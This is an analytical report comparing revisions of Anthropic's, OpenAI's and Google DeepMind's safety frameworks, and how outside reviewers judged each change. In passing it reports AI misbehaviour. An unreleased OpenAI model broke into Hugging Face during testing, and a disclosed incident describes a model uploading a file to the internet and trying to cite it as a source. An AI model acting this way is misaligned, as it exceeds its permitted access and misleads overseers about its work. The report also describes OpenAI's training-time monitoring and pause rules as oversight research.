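In the other edit, Anthropic added that its commitments about competitors don't prevent it from pausing in other cases, and that it "would strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic said this was already true under version 3.0, and it was, because a company can pause whether or not its policy says so. Williams and Freund had wondered whether Anthropic would pause if it couldn't meet even its unconditional promises. The new sentence doesn't settle that, because Anthropic could consider a pause, decide against it and still comply.

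Anthropic did later slow down voluntarily. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the company delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said that no security incident had prompted the decision. The delay is evidence that Anthropic was willing to pause, but not that it was obliged to, since InfoCom doesn't connect the delay with the policy.

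Anthropic updated its Frontier Safety Roadmap the same day it released version 3.1 of its policy. It had launched its "moonshot" security projects, so it replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals for the work. A comparison of only the policy texts would not show this change, even though many of the company's concrete plans are now in the Roadmap.

### Version 3.2: more power for the Trust

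Under version 3.1, Anthropic had to get an external review only for heavily redacted reports on "highly capable" models. Since version 3.2, it must also commission a review of all or part of a report whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The Trust must now approve the reviewers, whereas Anthropic previously only had to consult it. The company must also brief the Trust regularly.

The Trust, a body outside management, can now start a review. This is a clear improvement, and Anthropic described it accurately. It partly answers Stein-Perlman's 2024 complaint that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide everything. But those two still approve most Risk Reports and the releases that depend on them. A review that the Trust requests can also stay private, so the public might not learn what the reviewers found.

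### Version 3.3: novel weapons

The May revision changed the threshold for models that help people develop new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The right-hand column uses the wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), whose changelog lists no further change to this threshold.

| | Version 3.1 | Since version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | "Significantly" helps | Can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts |
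| Whom it helps | For example, a moderately resourced team backed by experts | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| Possible harm | "Far beyond" COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Comparison | Not stated | What the team could do with the best AI models of 2023 |

These changes raise the threshold in one respect and lower it in another. A model that helps a well-funded team with several difficult steps, but can't replace a leading specialist from design to deployment, could be above the old threshold and below the new one. A model that can replace the specialist, but only for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19, was below the old threshold and is above the new one. Anthropic wrote only that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern", without indicating either effect.

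The practical consequences are limited for now, because Anthropic's plan at this threshold is the same in both texts. The definition would matter more if the company adopted the stricter measures it recommends to the industry.

Version 3.3 also changed when Anthropic must publish an analysis of a new model between Risk Reports. Suppose a Risk Report covers model A, and Anthropic then releases B, which is much more capable than A, and C, which is slightly more capable than B. Under version 3.1, C needs its own analysis because it is much more capable than A. Since version 3.3, it doesn't need one if Anthropic has already published an analysis of B's risks, for instance in B's system card. This avoids repetition, but several small increases in capability can add up to a large one before the next Risk Report.

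Another change, which no changelog entry mentions, narrowed which internal models the reports must cover. Under version 3.1, an internal model belonged in a Risk Report if it posed significant new risks at any of the four capability thresholds. Under version 3.4, the risks must concern misalignment or automated research, so Anthropic can leave out a model it uses only internally if the model's only significant new risk is that it could help a weapons programme. Anthropic may have reasoned that outsiders can't misuse a model they can't access, but someone who stole the model could.

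### Version 3.4: a higher bar for AI research

In July, Anthropic changed the AI research threshold again. To meet it, AI progress must now be twice as fast as it would be without AI's contributions, and also twice as fast as the fastest pace that Anthropic observed over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. The trend must also seem "likely" to lead to even greater acceleration, where version 3.1 used the word "could".

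Suppose the fastest earlier pace was 10 units of progress a year, and that without AI's help, scarce computing power would since have cut it to 5. If AI tools raise the pace to 12, version 3.1's requirement of a doubling is met, since 12 is more than twice 5. Version 3.4 also requires a pace of at least 20, twice the earlier peak, so the model stays below the threshold. The new clause is weaker because it excludes some models that the old one covered and adds none.

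Anthropic acknowledged this effect in the changelog but not on its website. It explained that the threshold is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems improve their successors ever faster. If AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress may continue at a steady rate. That is a good reason not to announce an intelligence explosion, but a weaker reason to postpone safeguards. A model that does much of a laboratory's research would be worth stealing even if overall progress were steady, and Anthropic's own recommendations for the industry call for strong protection against theft at this threshold.

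The problem is smaller because a model also crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, however fast the field is moving. But this test is very demanding. Anthropic says in the policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible, but it hasn't added any.

The definition also determines which models count as "highly capable", and so when the policy may require an external review or a delay. Two weeks before it released version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that ruling out the lower AI research threshold, then still in force, was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It then dropped that threshold and revised the remaining one twice in just over four months. The threshold may be hard to define, as the company says, and nothing in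 the documents shows that a model was about to cross it. Still, Karnofsky's account of the pressure to conclude that models are below the upper thresholds is a reason to have someone outside the company review these edits.

### Who sees the Risk Reports

Under version 3.0, all regular-clearance staff received the complete Risk Reports. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to give the full text to at least 200 employees of its choosing, and the rest receive a copy with minimal redactions. Anthropic argued that a growing company needs to restrict its most sensitive information. The change leaves fewer employees to act as an internal check, since the policy relies on those with the full report to object if the public version leaves out too much.

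Version 3.4 lets a Risk Report describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so it can leave out a model released in the meantime. Anthropic published its next report on 14 August with a coverage date of 15 July, the full 30 days earlier. The company wanted to avoid rushing its analysis of recent changes, a reason similar to the one it gave in 2024 for its longer testing interval. This delay has a fixed limit, which makes it easier to check.

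Anthropic must now disclose every redaction in the public report. It said its previous report already did this, so the new clause makes an existing practice a requirement. The company also "clarified" that several external reviewers can divide a report among themselves, as long as at least one reads each part. Under version 3.1, reviewers were to receive the report with only legally necessary redactions. A biologist and a security expert may each judge their own section better than a generalist would, but a reviewer who sees only one section would struggle to comment on the overall risk.

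### An automatic log of the policy page

ConductAtlas, an outside service, tracks Anthropic's policy page. Its *Classifier Regular Update Requirement* (2026) records a sentence saying that the company's classifiers "will be regularly updated", along with the dates on which the service captured the page. It calls the clause "common" because the service found similar ones on 139 of the 343 platforms it monitors. It gives the clause no direction label.

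ConductAtlas files the sentence as a requirement, although it comes from plans that Anthropic published in October 2024 and introduced as "non-binding descriptions". A person therefore needs to check the labels in a log of this kind. ConductAtlas's labels are a poor guide to what the company has promised, but its dated copies could help someone prove that Anthropic had edited the page.

### OpenAI's announced rewrite

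In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had another reason to reconsider its framework besides Astra's possible Critical rating. During testing, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI said Astra had not taken part. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites both the possible rating and the break-in.

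Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI thought its framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. Constantin dates most of the framework to December 2023, which understates how much OpenAI changed in the second version.

OpenAI changed its practices before changing its framework. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a monitoring system that examines a model's internal activity as the model generates each piece of text. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. Staff are expected to pause the training or evaluation if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert about a likely serious security violation is false. The rule covers reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and evaluations that involve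 tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

According to Constantin, OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do. The new rule is stricter and much more specific than the second framework's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. But OpenAI announced the rule outside the framework and could relax it without issuing a new version of the framework.

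OpenAI's existing framework also had some effect. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. Stein-Perlman had expected OpenAI's leadership to do whatever it wanted regardless of the framework. The slowdown is some evidence against that, although the leadership had other reasons for caution after the break-in.

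When OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September, its announcement still linked to the April 2025 post about version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. The company had therefore not updated the framework first, although it had expected to.

It is also not entirely clear who will carry out the next version. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. Comparing framework texts wouldn't settle the matter, because a company can reorganise the staff who carry out a policy without editing its text.

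### What OpenAI published instead

On 16 September, OpenAI released a separate framework for disclosing misalignment incidents, cases where its models behave in unintended ways. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that researchers refer such cases to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. OpenAI disclosed six incidents at the same time. In one, a model couldn't find the information it needed for a test, so it uploaded a file to the internet and tried to cite it as a source. The disclosures are useful evidence about safeguards, but OpenAI still decides which cases qualify. It said it wanted to develop more objective criteria with others.

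OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, explains how the company contains, tests and monitors its models from training to release. Like the disclosure framework, it is a separate publication, not a third version of the Preparedness Framework. Outside readers therefore have no new text to compare with version 2 and can't yet tell whether the rewrite will strengthen or weaken the Critical clause.

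InfoCom reported on 1 December that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, had proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed a limit, and the industry could raise the limits as safety methods improved. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. As in Anthropic's third policy, the most ambitious safeguards depend on other companies adopting them too, though OpenAI has not withdrawn its own promises in version 2.

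OpenAI suggests basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. Perplexity would be a poor substitute for the thresholds in version 2, since two models that predict text equally well can differ greatly in their ability to carry out a cyberattack.

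## Where the labels diverged, clause by clause

Outside readers mostly agreed on whether a revision loosened a promise, but often disagreed on whether the company was right to loosen it. The table covers ten changes that at least two readers judged. "Direction" is whether they agreed that the company now promises more, less or something vaguer. "Desirability" is whether they agreed in welcoming or regretting the change on balance. One label for the 2025 footnote on insiders comes from The Midas Project's *How Anthropic's AI Safety Framework Misses the Mark* (2025), which accuses Anthropic of weakening its policy through last-minute changes.

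| Change | One reader | Another reader | Same direction? | Same desirability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops persuasion (2025) | Stein-Perlman: "seems right" | Mowshowitz: "not okay" | Yes | No |
| OpenAI drops "unknown unknowns" (2025) | Stein-Perlman: good | Mowshowitz: a mistake | Yes | No |
| OpenAI makes autonomy and replication research categories (2025) | Stein-Perlman: a good addition | Mowshowitz: a demotion | No | No |
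| OpenAI makes third-party audits optional (2025) | Stein-Perlman: "weaker but more honest" | Mowshowitz: "plenty of outs" | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI adds a marginal-risk clause (2025) | Stein-Perlman: good | Mowshowitz: acceptable | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic rewrites the ASL-3 deployment standard (2024) | SaferAI: vaguer, worrying | Stein-Perlman: weaker, "OK" | Yes | No |
| Anthropic rewrites the ASL-3 security standard (2024) | SaferAI: vaguer | Greenblatt: less vague | No | No |
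| Anthropic narrows protection against insiders (2025) | Greenblatt: weakened | The Midas Project: weakened | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic drops its pause commitment (2026) | Williams and Freund: preferable to keeping it | The Midas Project: "changing the rules" | Yes | No |
| Anthropic introduces Risk Reports (2026) | Williams and Freund: a step forward | Mowshowitz: useful | Yes | Yes |

The readers agree on the direction of 8 of the 10 changes and on the desirability of 4. These counts are this report's own small tally, not a reliability study, which would have several people independently apply a fixed set of labels to the same pairs of clauses. These readers chose what to comment on and sometimes influenced one another. Stein-Perlman checked the ASL-3 standards because someone asked him about SaferAI's claim, and he changed his mind about security after reading Greenblatt's comment.

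Some of the entries are also inferences. Stein-Perlman never wrote that OpenAI had weakened its framework by dropping persuasion and "unknown unknowns". The table counts both as agreement on direction because the company promised less after deleting them. Without those two rows, the fractions would be 6 of 8 and 4 of 8. Agreement on desirability would fall to 3 of 10 if the table included the view of the Future of Life Institute's panel, which cited OpenAI's marginal-risk clause as a weakened pledge.

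Agreement on direction is also less impressive than it looks, because most of these changes loosened something. Two readers who randomly labeled 80% of changes weaker and 20% stronger would still agree on 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Two readers who judged desirability by coin toss would agree half the time. With only ten rows, neither observed agreement rate is far enough from these figures to support a firm conclusion, but the individual disagreements are still informative.

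### The old text or the old practice

A reader can compare a new clause with the wording it replaced or with what the company had been doing. Stein-Perlman did both for OpenAI's audits, calling the new clause "weaker" than the old wording but "more honest" because it ended a promise that OpenAI had ignored.

Mowshowitz also gave OpenAI some credit for making it very clear that the framework doesn't commit the company to anything, which he thought was much better than pretending to make commitments. The two reviewers therefore mostly agree here, while someone who compared just the texts would record only a loss.

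When past practice is the baseline, a company can get a more favorable label by neglecting a promise before withdrawing it. If OpenAI had commissioned every audit it promised, Stein-Perlman would have had no reason to call the new wording more honest, and the same edit would only have weakened the text. It is better to give two labels, as he did, because a single label would leave out either the broken promise or the weaker text.

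The same question came up over Anthropic's pause commitment, which Williams and Freund had never expected the company to act on. In *A Matter of Trust*, the first of his two posts titled *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz recalls that Hubinger once saw a substantial chance that the policy would force Anthropic to pause. Oliver Habryka, the forum commenter who called the 2026 rewrite a broken promise, had set up a prediction market on whether this would happen. By April 2026 the market's estimate was about 0%.

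Doubting that Anthropic would ever pause makes the loss seem smaller, but it doesn't change what the old text required. The doubt could also prove wrong, and Mowshowitz promised to admit his mistake publicly if Anthropic ever does pause for an extended period at significant cost to itself.

### Vagueness as weakness or as room to adapt

SaferAI and Stein-Perlman both thought Anthropic had loosened its ASL-3 deployment standard in 2024. SaferAI thought the change made the company less accountable, but Stein-Perlman thought the company needed the flexibility.

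In a post about several companies' frameworks, Stein-Perlman, who is generally critical of vague policies, described a "maximally lazy" policy, written to look like a safety framework without making the company do anything differently. It would have vague or extremely high thresholds, poor or unspecified tests, no accountability measures, and a response that amounted to little more than a promise to make the model safe.

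He could accept the ASL-3 rewrite and still dislike vague policies largely because he cared about accountability. He wanted general promises to come with strong outside audits, and Anthropic offered none, so his view is closer to SaferAI's worry than the "No" in the table suggests.

In version 3.0, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that they have controlled each major risk. In *Dive Into The Details*, his second post on the rewrite, Mowshowitz complained that precise language had become vague throughout. He wrote that a company can always produce an argument that convinces itself if it wants to badly enough. He added that even readers who trust Anthropic to judge its own arguments might not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to judge theirs.

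He also considered the objection that, if someone else had the decision, a government with a veto over model releases could use it to pressure companies for unrelated purposes. He accepted that this was a real danger, but concluded that the requirements should be more concrete until there is a process people can trust. Williams and Freund put more weight on the need to adapt, and warned the industry against settling on one approach too early.

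These positions conflict less than they seem to. A company may need to choose its own methods, but that doesn't mean it should also decide whether they worked. The ASL-3 rewrite let Anthropic do both, and the defence of flexibility mainly supports letting it choose its methods.

### Different views of which risks matter

Stein-Perlman and Mowshowitz disagreed about persuasion because they worried about different dangers. In his review of OpenAI's second framework, Stein-Perlman called even biological, chemical and cyber misuse "relatively low-stakes" in general, at least for models that a company runs on its own servers. He expected small-scale misuse to come first, which would give the company time to notice and withdraw the model. Most of his criticism concerned misaligned models, so it mattered little to him that OpenAI had dropped persuasion, a category mainly about influence on public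 opinion.

Mowshowitz believed OpenAI had excluded persuasion because it saw the harms as ordinary and reversible, but he doubted that people would correct a harm once a model had persuaded them not to. He traced the relevant test, that a harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable", to an earlier proposal by Meta. He also asked o3, OpenAI's own model, to assess the company's argument. The response described the argument as coherent but "strategically unconvincing" and included a recommendation to restore persuasion at least as a research category. This is weak evidence, since a model's answer can depend heavily on how someone asks the question.

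Views about risk also affect how readers interpret a company's silence. Anthropic gave no reason for leaving cyber operations out of version 3.0, so readers could only guess. Williams and Freund suggested that the company might now think cyber operations were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz suggested nearly the opposite, that its model might have passed every test of dangerous cyber abilities. Anthropic would have removed a minor concern in the first case, but in the second it would have stopped listing a danger just as its models became able to cause it.

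Stein-Perlman and Mowshowitz disagreed about autonomy for a simpler reason. They matched the new clause with different parts of the old framework. Stein-Perlman treated OpenAI's research categories as a new list and approved of it. Mowshowitz looked for the beta's autonomy category and found parts of it on the new list, with less protection. As a result, they disagreed even about whether the change was an improvement.

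### Safeguards now or safeguards later

Williams and Freund emphasised that Anthropic was not lowering any of its existing protections when it dropped the pause commitment. Mowshowitz focused more on what would bind the company in future, and concluded that it had "almost no meaningful commitments" left about decisions to release models. He also noticed that Anthropic no longer promised to maintain its ability to pause, and feared that it would be unprepared if it ever wanted to pause.

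Both accounts can be true. A label based on current safeguards is easier to check, but it can miss most of the effect of a revision.

Readers also disagreed about whether the change was a natural step. In the introduction to version 3.0, Anthropic says it always intended the policy to be "a living document". Mowshowitz thought it misleading to present the rewrite as a natural extension of that idea. He argued that the 2024 marginal-risk clause had depended on what a competitor did, whereas Anthropic was now willing to reach a threshold first, even if this added considerably to the risk.

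The Midas Project shares more of Williams and Freund's reasoning than its label suggests. Brittney Gallagher, who wrote its article, argued that the old policy failed because its requirements applied only to Anthropic, not because they were wrong in themselves. The Midas Project cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate promises that reduced their returns.

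Gallagher and the GovAI reviewers thus agree that competition made the promise hard to keep, and differ mainly over how much credit Anthropic deserves.

### The promise or the decision to drop it

People disagreed about Anthropic's pause commitment for another reason. *A Matter of Trust* quotes a forum user who observed that critics of the change tended to talk about broken promises and duties, while defenders talked about consequences. Someone can accept both arguments. Habryka, for example, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, given the company's aims. He also thought people should hold the company to account for making and then breaking the promise.

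A bare label such as "bad" is too ambiguous to capture Mowshowitz's position. It might mean that Anthropic should have kept the promise, that it should never have made it, or that it owes something to the people who relied on the promise. Mowshowitz mostly meant the last two. He wrote that openly withdrawing a commitment shows more integrity than silently breaking it later or, especially, quietly changing the policy just before a release. But he thought the company still had to face consequences, because people had relied on its promises when making important decisions.

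Other people he quoted agreed that Anthropic had withdrawn something but disagreed about what this meant. A commentator who writes as davidad thought voluntary slowdowns had made sense in 2024, when they might have led to an international agreement. He thought such an agreement was no longer plausible and wrote that Anthropic was "doing good here". Sam Bowman, who works at Anthropic, endorsed the first part of this argument. He said the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be, and that its new commitments still had some force.

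Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, said he did not feel betrayed because he had never had any confidence in the policy. The angriest readers of a revision may be those who believed the earlier version, so their anger doesn't show that the new text is worse than a calmer critic thinks.

### Who compared which revision

The table of coverage lists the main comparisons by revision. "Words" means that the reader used ordinary language and no points or grades.

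| Revision | Reader | Method | Scale | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 (October 2024) | Stein-Perlman | Paired quotations with comments | Words | None; several clauses weaker |
| Anthropic 2.0 | SaferAI | Ratings of risk management | 0 to 5 | Down from 2.2 to 1.9 |
| Google DeepMind 2 (February 2025) | LessWrong reviewer | Review of the main clauses | Words | A step forward |
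| Anthropic 2.1 (March 2025) | Freelance journalist | Check of one dropped promise | Words | Backpedalling |
| OpenAI 2 (April 2025) | Stein-Perlman | Comments by topic | Words | "Clearly better", still inadequate |
| OpenAI 2 | Mowshowitz | Comparison with his review of the beta | Words | On net "a step backwards" |
| Anthropic 2.2 (May 2025) | Greenblatt | Analysis of one footnote | Words | Weakened |
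| Anthropic 2.2 | The Midas Project | Critique of the whole policy | Words | Weakened |
| Google DeepMind 3 (September 2025) | SaferAI | Scores on 65 criteria | 0 to 100% | Lower on several criteria |
| Anthropic 3.0 (February 2026) | Williams and Freund | List of six changes, then reasons for and against | Words | More positive than at first |
| Anthropic 3.0 | Mowshowitz | One post on trust, one on details | Words | Promises broken, but openly |
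| Anthropic 3.0 | The Midas Project | Log of policy changes | Words | "Changing the rules" |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 (April 2026) | Member of GovAI's team | Review of the new text against earlier ones | Words | Meaningful improvement |
| Anthropic 3.1 to 3.4 (April to July 2026) | None found | | | |

Of these twelve revisions, four had at least two readers, four had one and four had none. Controversy and size probably explain much of the difference. Anthropic's two big rewrites and OpenAI's second framework received detailed reviews, while Anthropic's last four updates were small and followed a change that people had already debated fully. But two readers noticed version 2.2, which was also small.

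Stein-Perlman's coverage had a gap even while he was active. The list of posts on AI Lab Watch has none between November 2024 and April 2025, a period in which Google DeepMind published its second version and Anthropic published version 2.1.

The uneven coverage makes it hard to compare companies. Google DeepMind's two most favorable reviews came from people who don't appear elsewhere in the table. Its revisions may have been better, or these reviewers may have been more generous than Mowshowitz. Only SaferAI compared revisions from both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and it thought both companies had got worse. Nobody in the table reviewed both of Anthropic's big rewrites, so there is no single set of standards for judging which lost more.

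Two regular surveys are missing from the table because they don't compare versions clause by clause. METR records which elements each framework contains on a given date. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades whole companies and reports that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. A company's rank can change because a rival got better or worse. The evidence also varies between companies because, according to Axios, xAI and three others did not answer the institute's survey.

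### The readers' own ties

Several of these readers have connections that could influence their judgement, and most disclose them. Stein-Perlman described AI Lab Watch at its launch as unfunded and unaffiliated. Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, one of the companies it scored. The Midas Project relies on donations, and it campaigns to change the companies it monitors.

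GovAI says that posts on its research blog represent their authors' views, not the organisation's, and directs readers to its approach to conflicts of interest. Williams and Freund thanked eight people for comments on their post, including Markus Anderljung, who helped write GovAI's grading rubric.

METR helped create the kind of document it now surveys, and Karnofsky was defending his own work in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

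Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, criticised OpenAI's marginal-risk clause more than a year before the institute's index listed the clause among the weakened pledges. The panel's experts came from outside the institute and may well have reached their view independently, but the two criticisms shouldn't count as coming from unrelated organisations.

The readers also rely on one another. The Midas Project cited Mowshowitz and Adler when it rejected OpenAI's reading of the misalignment clause, and Mowshowitz drew on Habryka's account of private conversations with Anthropic's staff. This is not improper in a small field, and it can correct mistakes. But when two readers give a clause the same label, one may have borrowed the other's reading instead of comparing the texts, so whether they worked independently is worth checking.
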